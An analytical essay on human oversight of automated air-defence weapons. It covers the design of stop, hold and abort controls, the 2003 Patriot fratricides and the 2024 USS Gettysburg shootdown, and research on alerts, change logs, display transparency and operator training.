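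Puscas counts both physical buttons and touchscreens as parts of an interface. An operator can find a button in a fixed place without opening a menu, which is an advantage for a stop that covers the whole weapon. To stop the weapon on just one track, the operator has to select something on the display anyway.

An abort should be better protected against accidental use than a hold, because it destroys a missile that the ship may need. But extra protection takes time. In the invented example of a 10-second missile flight, the operator had 5 seconds to abort, and a confirmation box that takes 2 seconds to answer would use 40% of that. A hinged cover over the control would also prevent accidental presses, and the operator could lift it while still deciding.

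The time it takes to pass an order down limits who can usefully give it. Say a battalion officer notices the mistake as the abort window opens, takes 3 seconds to call the battery, and the battery crew takes another 3 to respond. The order reaches the missile a second too late. Either the battery crew must be free to abort without asking, or the battalion needs its own abort control.

It makes sense to let anyone at the consoles impose a hold, but only the person with authority to fire lift it. Two units may disagree about a target, with one ordering a stop while the other reports an attack. Giving the stop order priority until someone resolves the conflict would suit mixed traffic, but it would suit a ship under ballistic missile attack much less well.

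American forces use "bittersweet" as a warning from outside that friendly fire may be about to happen or that a neutral is in danger. It is not an order to cease or hold fire. Unless standing instructions make the warning an automatic hold on the track concerned, someone still has to give the order, and everyone who hears the warning may assume that somebody else will.

### Returning to automatic operation

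Lifting a stop can fire the weapon, because the computer may go on choosing targets while the stop is in force, and the stop may be the only thing preventing a shot. Hawley recounts that in 2003 the batteries were still in automatic mode when an order came to bring launchers to ready, and the system fired automatically and destroyed a Navy jet.

A crew can avoid this by restoring the weapon in a fixed order:

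1. Put the weapon in approval mode while the launchers are still in standby or the firing inhibit is still on.
2. Review every track that the weapon would engage, and keep a hold on any that remain doubtful.
3. Bring the launchers to ready, or lift the inhibit, and confirm that nothing fires.
4. State which targets automatic mode will cover and for how long, then switch to it.

Raising the launchers to ready first would remove the protection, because the system could then fire on any target already selected before the crew had reviewed it. The wording of the order also matters, because a crew told only to "Bring your launchers to ready" has to remember which mode to use, while "Launchers to ready, approval mode" states it.

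The system can list pending shots before it accepts a switch to automatic, so the operator sees that the switch would fire at two tracks immediately. It could also require new approval for any track that appeared during the stop, because the crew has not yet judged that track and, having just dealt with one mistake, may not notice that the situation has changed.

A crew under attack may not have time for all of this. A shorter version restores automatic fire only for targets that are hard to misidentify, such as fast, high objects in one sector, and keeps everything else in approval mode.

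### When a stop leaves the ship exposed

One objection to an easy stop is that a nervous crew will use it too often, and a single real missile let through could sink the ship. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Air Force imposed a broad stop by requiring its approval for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. In Hawley's view, this rule removed Patriot from the fight. Patriot did not launch again in that campaign, and Hawley adds that, luckily, no more ballistic missiles came.

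A narrow stop reduces the danger, but it takes longer to choose. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a ship in veto mode faces a real missile and its computer has also mistaken a friendly helicopter for a threat. The weapon will fire at the helicopter at 13 seconds and must fire at the missile by 20 seconds. The operator notices the mistake at 10 seconds.

| Operator's action | Helicopter | Missile |
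|---|---|---|
| Find the helicopter's track and reject it (4 s) | Stop arrives at 14 s, too late | Weapon fires in time |
| Stop all firing (1 s), then sort out the whole picture (12 s) | Safe at 11 s | Firing resumes at 23 s, too late |
| Stop all firing (1 s), reject the helicopter (4 s), then release the rest (2 s) | Safe at 11 s | Firing resumes at 17 s, in time |

The combination works because the operator uses the general stop only for the few seconds that the narrow one needs. The release also has to be quick and predictable. If lifting the general stop took 6 seconds instead of 2, firing would resume at 21 seconds and the missile would get through. The fixed restoration sequence described above would be too slow here, so the design needs a control that releases everything except the rejected track.

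Selecting the helicopter's track as soon as it looked doubtful would have been better still. The operator might then have rejected it in 1 second, and the rest of the defence would not have paused. A preset exclusion around the helicopter's route could have removed the need for a decision, but it would also have left a gap that a real missile might have come through.

A narrow stop doesn't help if the crew misidentifies the target. Rejecting a track that turns out to be an attacking missile leaves the ship exposed to that missile, even if the other defences are working well. A close-in gun left in automatic operation may still shoot it down, provided the crew has not also inhibited the gun and nothing friendly is within its range.

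## What went wrong with Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft within 11 days in 2003, and the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a jet from its own carrier group in December 2024. The 2003 shootdowns killed three aviators. Both aviators in the jet Gettysburg hit ejected and survived. In all three cases, someone had the means to prevent the shot or a chance to stop the missile but did not act in time.

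### The British Tornado

The Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait at 23:48 GMT on 22 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. Much of the case concerns identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radar unit sends a radio query and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically.

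| Stage | What the equipment showed | What people believed | Chance to prevent the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before take-off | The Tornado's IFF passed its ground check | The IFF worked | A second check in the air |
| The Tornado starts to descend | Patriot displayed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery | The battery was under attack | Wait for the track to change |
| The battery sends an IFF query | No reply | The track could still be a missile | Ask another unit, through a radio relay |
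| About a minute to decide | The track met all the criteria for a missile | The rules allowed a shot in self-defence | Don't launch |

The crew launched a missile that killed both airmen. The summary does not include Patriot's firing mode, but its account that the crew launched the missile is consistent with Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's finding that a person confirmed the shot in some of the 2003 incidents.

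Patriot's computer mislabelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because the aircraft's descent matched very broad criteria, which covered many missile types from around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The criteria also counted a missing IFF reply as a sign of a missile, so a crew that treated the missing reply as separate confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice.

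The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. Cummings and colleagues give 15 seconds for rejecting a Patriot engagement, but their figure describes automatic mode in general. The board's figure is the better guide to this engagement because the board had witness statements and shared information with the American investigators. One minute is more than twice the 26 seconds that the inattentive operator needed in the earlier worked example.

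The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training dealt with generic threats more than with false alarms. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) quotes a Patriot platoon leader who said of this training that "all it trains you to do is just react". A crew that believes a missile is heading for its own radar also has a strong reason not to wait.

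Other units might have helped, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, but it also thought a power failure had probably disabled the Tornado's IFF. If that failure affected every mode, the missing codes made no difference.

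The American and British inquiries emphasised different causes. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), U.S. Central Command said that Patriot misidentified the aircraft because the aircraft's IFF had failed, and that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules themselves as a contributory factor, along with the training, the criteria and the aircraft's route. The British account is more useful to a designer, because equipment will sometimes fail and the other factors determine whether a failure leads to a shot.

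### The U.S. Navy jet

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers in standby, apparently for a second look at each target. On 2 April 2003, this precaution, which Hawley describes, failed:

1. The computer identified a ballistic missile and selected it as a target. The track was in fact a Navy F/A-18.
2. The system couldn't fire, because the launchers were in standby.
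3. An order came to bring the launchers to ready.
4. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired without any further command.
5. Nobody aborted the missile, which destroyed the jet and killed its pilot.

While the launchers were in standby, the battery worked somewhat like a weapon in approval mode, since nothing could launch until a person acted. But an order to prepare removed that protection without anyone having to decide about a particular target. In semi-automatic mode, a person would still have had to decide whether to fire after the same order.

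The order makes sense if the person who gave it thought the crew would ready the launchers first and decide whether to fire afterward. That would be mode confusion, although a crew member could also have known the mode and not realized what it meant for launchers returning from standby. Either way, the crew had their last chance to prevent the launch before the order, when they could have switched to semi-automatic mode or rejected the track. Once the launchers were ready, the veto period was too short to use.

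### Whether the officer could have aborted the missile

The Army board believed that the officer in charge still had enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and the investigators did have an advantage over the officer. They knew that the track was a jet, so every sign of a jet stood out to them. The officer's display showed a ballistic missile, and the officer had only the interceptor's flight time in which to doubt it.

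Some invented figures show how much depends on the officer's state of mind at launch. If the missile flies for 20 seconds and an abort takes 3 seconds to work, the officer must give the order within 17 seconds of launch. In the earlier example, the operator who was already following the track gave an order in 10 seconds and would be in time, while the inattentive operator took 23 seconds and would be too late. An officer who had not expected a launch would also need to work out why the system had fired.

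The board could be right that the evidence was there but wrong that a typical officer would have used it. One test would be to show other crews the same engagement, mixed with engagements of real ballistic missiles, without telling them which was which. If most of them aborted the shot at the jet but not the shots at missiles, the board's criticism would be fair. Without that comparison, its finding is weak grounds for blaming the officer.

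After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get approval before engaging. This moved the decision to people who might have a wider air picture but were further from the battery and took longer to reach. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rest of the campaign did not show whether Patriot units could have stopped one under the new rule.

### What Gettysburg's crew saw

Gettysburg ran air and missile defence for the strike group around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. On the night of 21 December 2024, the group had carried out its first strike on the Houthis and was defending itself against their response. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, so Gettysburg's crew had good reason to expect more attacks.

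The Navy released a redacted version of its investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the failure to a lack of joint training, cohesion across the group, and "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning colleagues did not challenge a mistake firmly enough to stop it.

| Time (GMT) | Equipment | People | Account |
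|---|---|---|---|
| About 18:00 to 21:00 | Link 16, which lets ships and aircraft share positions, is down | The group is striking Houthi positions and defending itself | *Five minutes of chaos* |
| Five hours before the shots | IFF fails five times | The crew resets it but does not tell the strike group | Shukla |
| 23:23 | Two tracks appear on Gettysburg | The crew takes two returning Super Hornets for cruise missiles | Shukla |
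| 23:25 | First missile launches | The captain has decided to engage | *Five minutes of chaos* |
| About 40 seconds later | Second missile launches | The crew engages the other jet | Shukla |
| Until almost 23:30 | A friendly track is visible to strike group staff | The battle watch captain gives no order to stop | *Five minutes of chaos* |

The times before the shots are somewhat uncertain, because Shukla puts the crew's radio call announcing the first shot at 23:24. On either timing, the crew had only a minute or two between detecting the tracks and firing.

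Several sources of information had failed at the same time. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the watch changed in the ship's combat information centre, the room where the crew tracks threats, as the jets were returning. A helicopter landing had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar, and an airborne radar plane had a fault. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the people on watch did not know their IFF wasn't working.

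The Tornado's IFF reply was missing because of a fault on the aircraft, while on Gettysburg the fault was in the ship's own equipment. Gettysburg's crew did not know about the fault, so they had no reason to discount a missing reply. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected other ships.

*Five minutes of chaos* reports that observers on Gettysburg also believed all friendly aircraft had landed, although defensive fighters, tankers and the radar plane were still in the air. In the earlier calculation, p was the chance that a target is harmless. If every friendly aircraft had landed, p would have been close to zero and firing would have been the sensible choice. The crew's estimate of p was too low because it didn't account for the friendly aircraft still flying.

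Lack of practice together made that mistake more likely. The Aviationist reports that Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. Gettysburg took no part in planning the strike. Its crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, and Shukla says these left out the plan for the defensive fighters.

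Some evidence on the tracks should have raised doubts. Shukla puts the leading jet at 300 knots, about 154 m/s, and passing 2,000 feet when the first missile launched. The second jet was at about 5,000 feet. The kind of cruise missile the French captain described flies at around 280 m/s, just above the sea. The jet had also checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, so somebody in the group knew what it was.

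### People decided to fire

Press accounts of the investigation do not give the mode of Gettysburg's Aegis system, so it is uncertain which doctrines were active. They do describe a decision to fire that involved the captain, the tactical action officer and the officer in charge of anti-aircraft warfare. The crew announced over the radio that it was engaging the track, and it also tracked a third friendly jet without firing at it. This fits a shot the crew approved much better than an automatic one.

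Investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also faulted crew members for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, which resembles automation bias. The captain had the authority and the means to stop the engagement, but he had low situation awareness, and the investigators found that his team couldn't help him regain it.

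The strike group used command by negation, in which a subordinate commander acts on the senior commander's known intentions unless the senior commander forbids it. Gettysburg's captain could therefore fire without asking, though the strike group could overrule him. In effect, the strike group supervised the ship in veto mode, even if the weapon was in approval mode. Shukla argues that this arrangement suits a force with working equipment and a clear air picture, and that the known faults called for tighter control.

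The captain told investigators he was surprised that the group had reassigned strike aircraft to defence, and he had called his superiors to voice concern. That was a sign that he and his superiors had different pictures of what was in the air. A commander who receives such a call could require approval for each shot until both have the same picture, although the delay might let a real cruise missile through.

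### Forty seconds and five minutes

The strike group had its first sign of trouble at 23:25, when its lawyer saw friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy cruise missile, according to *Five minutes of chaos*. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain still did not overrule the engagement or order anyone to break engage, hold fire or cease fire.

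This officer was probably on the strike group's staff and not in Gettysburg's crew, though the article does not say so outright. It introduces the officer while describing how the warning spread through the strike group, and the power to "negate" an engagement belonged to the level above the ship.

Intervention could have changed the outcome only early in those five minutes. The ship launched the second missile about 40 seconds after the first, so an order had to reach Gettysburg within that time to prevent the launch. After that, an abort could have helped only until the missile reached the second jet. The rest of the delay made no difference to the two jets already fired at, but it put other aircraft at risk, including the third jet.

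Forty seconds is enough time for an operator with the right track on screen, but it is short for a staff officer who must connect a confused radio call to a particular engagement, decide that the cruiser is wrong, and pass an order to it. If understanding the call took 20 seconds, deciding took 10, and passing the order and acting on it took another 10, no time would be left.

The investigators nevertheless thought the second shot was avoidable. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that they concluded people on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. They also found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot.

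Hawley's warning about hindsight also applies here, though less strongly to the second shot. By then, the strike group had friendly tracks on a display and a direct complaint on the radio, so the evidence did not depend on reading an ambiguous symbol correctly. The redacted accounts do not make clear who had both pieces of information in time.

The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire were "ignored or unheard", but does not say who made them. At least some attempts to stop the firing therefore apparently failed between the speaker and the crew. This does not contradict the finding about the battle watch captain, because other people could have made the calls. "Stop shooting at us" was also unlikely to work as an order, because it named neither the track nor the ship. A listener who believed that Gettysburg was firing at missiles might not have connected the words with the engagement.

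### Whether the ship stopped the second missile

Accounts differ on what happened to the second missile. The Associated Press reports that the ship stopped it shortly before impact. The aircrew said they used full power to get away, saw the missile's motor burn out, and watched it pass one or two plane lengths behind them before it hit the water. The Navy's summary calls the event a "near miss".

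Both versions could be true. In December 2024, Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into whether Gettysburg had switched off the missile's guidance. A missile that lost its guidance close to the jet would keep flying and could pass just behind it. The aircrew could not have told from the cockpit whether it missed because they manoeuvred or because the ship had stopped steering it.

The missile passed close enough to shake the aircraft but did not explode as it passed. This slightly supports the idea that the ship intervened late, but a faulty fuse could have had the same result. The crew saw the missile explode in the water, which is evidence against an abort that destroyed it in the air. The public evidence does not establish whether the ship aborted the missile or the missile missed.

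If the ship did intervene, its crew regained enough awareness to do so while the missile was in flight, without an order from the strike group's staff. Otherwise, the aircrew's manoeuvre and luck saved the second jet. Designers would need the ship's record of its commands to the missile before using Gettysburg as evidence that late aborts work or that they fail.

### How the causes compare

| Cause | Tornado, 2003 | Navy jet, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
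|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong identification | Jet labelled as an anti-radiation missile | Jet labelled as a ballistic missile | Jets taken for cruise missiles |
| Mode confusion | No evidence of it | Probable | No evidence about the firing mode |
| Unclear orders | None reported | "Ready" released a shot | Calls to stop went unheard or had no effect |
| Prompt to intervene | None | None before the launch | Friendly track and radio call after the first launch |

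Wrong identification is the only cause that all three cases clearly share. It came first each time, and every later safeguard depended on somebody doubting it. IFF could have corrected the error in the Tornado and Gettysburg cases, but neither the Tornado's crew nor Gettysburg's watch knew that their own IFF had failed. The crew had procedures for flying with a broken IFF but couldn't use them without knowing about the fault.

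Mode confusion mattered most in the 2003 shootdown of the Navy jet. A clearer mode display might have prevented that launch, but it would not have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because that crew meant to fire at what it thought was a missile. It also would not have corrected the Gettysburg captain's belief about the aircraft. Approval mode gave little protection in the Tornado and Gettysburg cases because the person approving the shot had also misidentified the aircraft.

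The Patriot crews had no clear outside warning before they fired. On Gettysburg, the best warnings came after the first launch, when only the second jet could still be saved. To save the first jet, someone needed to notice that friendly aircraft were still in the air, or that IFF was unreliable, before the tracks appeared.

Gettysburg also missed a chance to move its helicopter crew out of danger. Shukla writes that the helicopter was approaching the deck when the ship fired, and that nobody had told its crew about the engagement. The first launch dazzled their night-vision goggles. The ship waved them off from landing, but nobody ordered them to get clear of the area, and they were close by when the second missile launched.

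A better network might have helped the isolated Patriot battery. Defense.info's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* (2026) claims that a newer Army command system, IBCS, would likely have prevented an incident in Kuwait during a later American operation. The Gettysburg incident gives some reason for caution, because the ship already belonged to a network built to share tracks and identities, and its crew made the mistake when parts of that network failed without the right people knowing.

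### What a few accidents cannot establish about rates

The usual count for the 2003 campaign is 11 Patriot engagements, of which two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. That is a serious record, but 11 engagements are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. If each engagement had the same independent chance of hitting a friendly aircraft, a standard 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2% to 52%.

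Even that wide range is unreliable, because the two shootdowns were not independent. The first led units to put their launchers in standby, and an order reversing that step triggered the second. The chance of a mistake also varied with the target and the state of the battery's communications, so an engagement with a ballistic missile over empty desert is little guide to the danger to a jet descending towards an airfield.

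The 18% figure is a share of Patriot's shots, not the risk to each friendly flight. If 20,000 friendly flights had passed within reach of the batteries (an invented figure), two shootdowns would be one in 10,000 flights. A pilot would care more about that rate. Neither number measures how often crews stopped a wrong engagement, which is what someone judging the operators most needs to know.

Accident investigations also leave out the times when similar faults did no harm. Shukla reports that Gettysburg's log recorded an average of 11 IFF failures a day in the week before the shootdown, or about 77 in all. Most of them led to no known attack on a friendly aircraft, so an IFF failure alone was not enough to cause one. To estimate how much these failures raised the risk, investigators would need to know how often friendly aircraft came near the ship during a failure, and how often the crew identified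 them correctly by other means.

The same gap affects judgements about the crews. If a captain hesitates over a doubtful track and then lets a friendly jet land, there may be no investigation. If the Navy kept records of such cases, it could compare them with the Gettysburg case and see whether the crews that held fire had better information, more time, or someone who spoke up.

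## Shortening the delay through alerts, displays and training

A remedy saves time only if it shortens the part of the operator's response that causes the delay. An alarm might have helped the people on watch in Gettysburg, who didn't know that the ship's IFF had failed. It would have done little for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because they were already watching the track and had misjudged it.

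The inattentive operator in the earlier worked example sent the order 3 seconds too late for the 450 m/s missile. An alarm that cut the time to notice from 4 seconds to 1 would get the order out exactly at the deadline. A display that halved the 12 seconds needed to understand the situation would, alone, save 6 seconds and get the order out 3 seconds early.

| Part of operator time | Remedy | What can go wrong |
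|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Alerts, shorter turns at the screen | After many false alarms, the crew ignores the alert |
| Rebuilding situation awareness | A log of recent changes, early reports of a developing fault | The log omits a kind of change that nobody programmed |
| Deciding | Reasons for the machine's choice, practice with cases where it is wrong | Extra detail slows the crew |
| Acting | Practised stop orders | The crew acts from habit when it should think |
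| Confirming | A display of the result as well as the command | The sensor that reports the result may be at fault |

### Alerts and false alarms

An alert helps most if it comes well before the decision is due, because people who return to a task are slow at first. In *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, Altmann and Trafton (2007) studied more than 13,000 interruptions to a complex task and found that people kept getting faster over their first ten responses after an interruption, which took about 15 seconds. A Patriot operator has about the same time to reject an automatic engagement, according to Cummings and colleagues. If an alarm brought the operator back to the screen at the start of that period, they might not reach full speed before it ended.

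An early alert gets the crew looking before they have to decide anything. American ships got this kind of warning from the surveillance drones that preceded many Houthi attacks. A weapon could give a shorter warning by sounding a soft tone when the radar first detects something, without waiting for a firm track. In the worked example, that would give the operator a 6-second head start.

Reminding people what they were doing before an interruption seems to help less. Cummings and colleagues report that cues given just before an interruption had not shortened recovery, and in one study appeared to lengthen it. St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005), in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, argue that reminders suit tasks that don't change during the interruption, such as programming a video recorder. Aircraft keep moving while the operator looks away, so remembering the earlier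 situation isn't enough.

Cummings and colleagues describe research by McFarlane in which people performed better when they could negotiate when to be interrupted. When they had to respond immediately, they did so promptly but could make more mistakes. An alarm that demands an immediate response therefore suits a shot that is seconds away, while a mark that the operator can open when ready would be better for less urgent matters.

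Sound can reach an operator who is looking at another screen, and a vibrating seat or wristband might reach one in a noisy room. Cummings and colleagues accept that people can combine information from several senses, but say it isn't clear that displays using sound and touch help operators. Adding alarms can make things worse. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, hundreds of alarms and warnings went off within a very short time. The controllers coped by concentrating on several wrong explanations and ignoring information that didn't fit them.

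Even a fairly accurate alert system will produce mostly false alerts if mistakes are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 engagement in 100 is wrong, and that the system sounds an alert for 90% of the wrong engagements and 5% of the others. In 1,000 engagements, it would sound 9 correct alerts and about 50 false ones, so only 15% of alerts would be correct. A stricter system that sounded an alert for 70% of wrong engagements and 1% of the others would be correct 41% of the time, but it would miss 3 in 10 mistakes instead of 1 in 10.

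A designer could use both settings. The looser one would put a silent mark on the track, and the stricter one would sound the alarm.

Crews that hear many false alarms may respond late to a real one or stop responding. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites research which found that automation less than 75% reliable was worse than none. That figure comes from automated aids in general, so it doesn't set a minimum reliability for a missile crew's alarm. The same research found that people could manage imperfect automation if they knew beforehand what kind of errors it made and why. A crew should therefore learn what sets off its false alarms.

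Gettysburg's IFF failed about 11 times a day in the week before the shootdown. An alarm for each failure would have sounded roughly every two hours, and the crew might soon have dismissed it out of habit. A persistent "IFF unavailable" mark beside every track would have been harder to dismiss. It would also have appeared where someone might mistake a missing reply for evidence of a missile.

### Recovering the picture after an interruption

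An operator who looks away for 30 seconds has to find out what changed. St. John and colleagues compared ways to help with this in a simulation of naval air warfare. Thirty-five members of the public each watched about 50 aircraft and reported significant changes, such as a new aircraft appearing or an unknown one descending suddenly. Each of the three 15-minute sessions included about 36 such changes. The screen also went blank five times without warning, three times for 30 seconds and twice for two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

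One group had only the live picture. Another could also replay the missed period at 20 times normal speed, and a third had the same replay with red triangles marking the aircraft that had changed. The fourth group saw the triangles on the live picture. The fifth had a change log, a table listing the time of each change, the aircraft and what had happened to it. Selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map.

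| Aid | Speed | Missed changes | Wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current picture only | 17 s while watching, 23 s after an interruption | Many | Many |
| Replay | 22 s while watching, 32 s after an interruption | Little or no improvement | Little or no improvement |
| Replay with triangles | Slower than the log | Fewer than with no aid | More than with the log |
| Triangles on the live picture | Slower than the log | Few | Most of any group |
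| Change log | 1 s while watching, 10 s after an interruption | None | Fewest |

Overall, people using the log were 57% faster than those with no aid. The triangles drew attention to the right aircraft but didn't show what had changed, so people often guessed. A designer who measured only missed changes would have thought the triangles nearly as good as the log.

People responded more slowly with replay than with no aid, because they had to watch it before they could respond and missed changes while watching. They still used it about 30 times a session. Cummings and colleagues similarly describe operators who preferred three-dimensional aircraft symbols but did better with flat ones. Asking crews which display they like is therefore a poor way to choose one.

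The log is promising, but about seven people used each aid, and none of them had to decide whether to shoot. The log also added a row for every significant change, so the trial didn't test a log that missed changes or recorded false ones. Even with this log, people took 10 seconds on average to report a change after an interruption, probably because several changes were waiting to be reported. The log listed changes in order of time, but a weapon's log should probably put the track the weapon will fire at soonest at the top.

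A timeline can also present the same history. The University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* describes an interactive timeline on a side display, designed for people supervising a team. The timeline would suit an officer who has been talking to headquarters and needs the sequence of events more than the details of one aircraft.

Anyone coming on watch is, in effect, returning from a long interruption. The watch on Gettysburg changed as the jets were coming back, and observers believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. A log of launches and landings would have shown which aircraft were still in the air, but it would have helped only if the crew trusted it over what they had heard and somebody kept it up to date while Link 16 was down.

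### Reporting a fault before it reaches a limit

A change log records events, so it may miss a slow fault while automatic controls compensate for it. Cowen and Williams propose that the system report that it is compensating while it still has capacity to spare, an approach engineers call graceful degradation.

Their example is an unmanned boat that must hold its position to launch a weapon. If seaweed fouls its propeller, the boat increases engine power, and an operator who looks only at its position sees nothing wrong. Cowen and Williams want the display to show how fast the problem is growing as well as the fault itself. The operator can then work out how long is left:

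Warning time = (limit − present effort) ÷ rate of increase

Suppose, with invented figures, that the engines need 60% of full power to hold position, and that the seaweed raises the power needed by 2 percentage points a minute. If the system reports the problem at 70%, the operator has (100 − 70) ÷ 2 = 15 minutes to act before the boat starts to drift, compared with no time if it reports only at 100%.

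In air defence, the equivalent would be a computer that loses IFF and continues to label tracks by speed, height and direction. The labels look the same, although less evidence supports them. Under Cowen and Williams's approach, the display would mark the labels as less well supported from the first failure, and the system would reduce its level of automation. The proposal has no trial results. It also brings back the problem of false alarms, because complex equipment often compensates for something, and a crew that saw every adjustment would stop reading the reports.

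### Showing what the machine will do and why

An operator with a veto needs to know the weapon's current mode, its next target, and how much time is left to stop it. A countdown should run to the last moment when a stop would still work. In the earlier example of a 10-second missile flight, the operator could abort only until 3 seconds before interception, so a clock counting down to interception would still have shown 3 seconds when it was already too late.

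The operator also needs a reason to believe or doubt the target's label. Researchers call a display transparent if it gives such reasons. Barnes and colleagues describe three levels of transparency. The first shows what the machine is doing and plans to do, the second adds its reasoning, and the third adds the outcome it predicts.

Mercado and colleagues tested these levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles through 24 missions, eight at each level. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second. The recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. A participant who always accepted the recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time.

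Barnes and colleagues found that people made better choices when the display showed more information. At the two higher levels of transparency, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations and rejected fewer right ones. Response time didn't increase, although earlier studies had found that people needed longer to read the extra information. This is evidence that transparency improves accuracy, but not that it makes operators faster.

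The agent in this experiment was wrong far more often than a fielded weapon should be, which gave participants good reason to keep checking. A missile crew that had seen hundreds of correct labels might stop reading the explanations. The participants also chose plans for vehicles, which is a different task from deciding within seconds whether to stop a missile.

Barnes and colleagues report mixed results from displays that also show how uncertain the machine is. In a follow-up to Mercado's experiment, this information improved performance, most clearly when people needed to reject a wrong recommendation, but it gave no advantage in two experiments with a small robot that accompanied infantry. The evidence was thin at that stage, and a report by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, counted only five studies that had varied the level of transparency.

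In a simulated convoy, short written reasons made operators less likely to accept bad route changes, but superfluous information made their performance worse. Cummings and colleagues report that when military personnel tried two displays for assigning missiles to missions, the detailed one gave them too much work, while the graphical summary left out details they needed to understand the problem. One solution would be to put a one-line reason beside the track and let the operator open the full explanation.

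That line should include whatever doesn't fit the label. Gettysburg's display could have noted that the first jet was flying slower and higher than a typical anti-ship cruise missile. In Hawley's account of the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the ballistic missile on the screen was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. The interceptor's seeker found no missile there and picked up the Navy jet instead. A description of the target couldn't have helped with that error, but the display might have shown whether any other radar had the same track.

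### Training for the machine's mistakes

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for teaching "rote drills" where crews needed judgement. Hawley and colleagues accept that drills suit jobs with a fixed order of steps, such as setting up a battery. In an air battle, the crew must decide what to do next from what it sees, and different actions may lead to the same result. A trainee could pass a test on every separate task without understanding the battle.

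Hawley and colleagues want operators to become experts, which takes long practice under a coach who explains why each decision was right or wrong. They cite an estimate of at least 5,000 hours for a complex activity, or two years of full-time effort. Other researchers put it at 10,000. The Army allowed much less time than the two organisations that Hawley and colleagues chose for comparison:

| Job | Time to qualify | How people spend it |
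|---|---|---|
| U.S. Patriot officer | About 8 months | 4 months of Patriot training, then as little as 4 in a unit |
| U.S. Patriot enlisted assistant | About 9 months | Nearly 5 months on a course that is more than half maintenance, then as little as 4 in a unit |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months | Courses alternating with time in a unit |
| U.S. en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at an academy, then 2 to 3 years as an apprentice |

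These figures date from 2006, and the Israeli total includes general officer training, which presumably does little for console skills. Israeli crews also lost their place on alert duty if they failed a periodic test. The comparison shows that other organisations thought the work needed longer preparation, but it includes no error rates, so it can't show how many mistakes the extra months prevent. Hawley and colleagues don't claim that either organisation has found the right length of training.

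More time in the same exercises may not help much. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended training crews on confusing scenarios, with surprises they had not been briefed on. Hawley and colleagues agree, but they warn against just adding the incidents of 2003 to the programme, because crews would learn to recognise those cases and could still miss a different fault. Hawley and colleagues also find that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start playing to win.

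The exercises should also include many engagements in which the machine is right. If every odd-looking track in training turned out to be friendly, crews would learn to stop too many shots. Hawley and colleagues want operators to trust the system more in some situations than in others, which requires knowing how reliable it is at each function, what makes it fail, and when those failures are likely. The developers must find this out through demanding tests and be "brutally honest" about the results. Even then, Hawley and colleagues aren't sure that well-prepared operators could tell these situations apart.

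Automated weapons are also hard for beginners to learn on. The system filters out much of the information that would teach them to recognise patterns, and it may not let them take part in the engagement. Hawley and colleagues leave open whether trainees should start on a less automated version. One way to try this would be to have trainees identify tracks before the computer displays its label.

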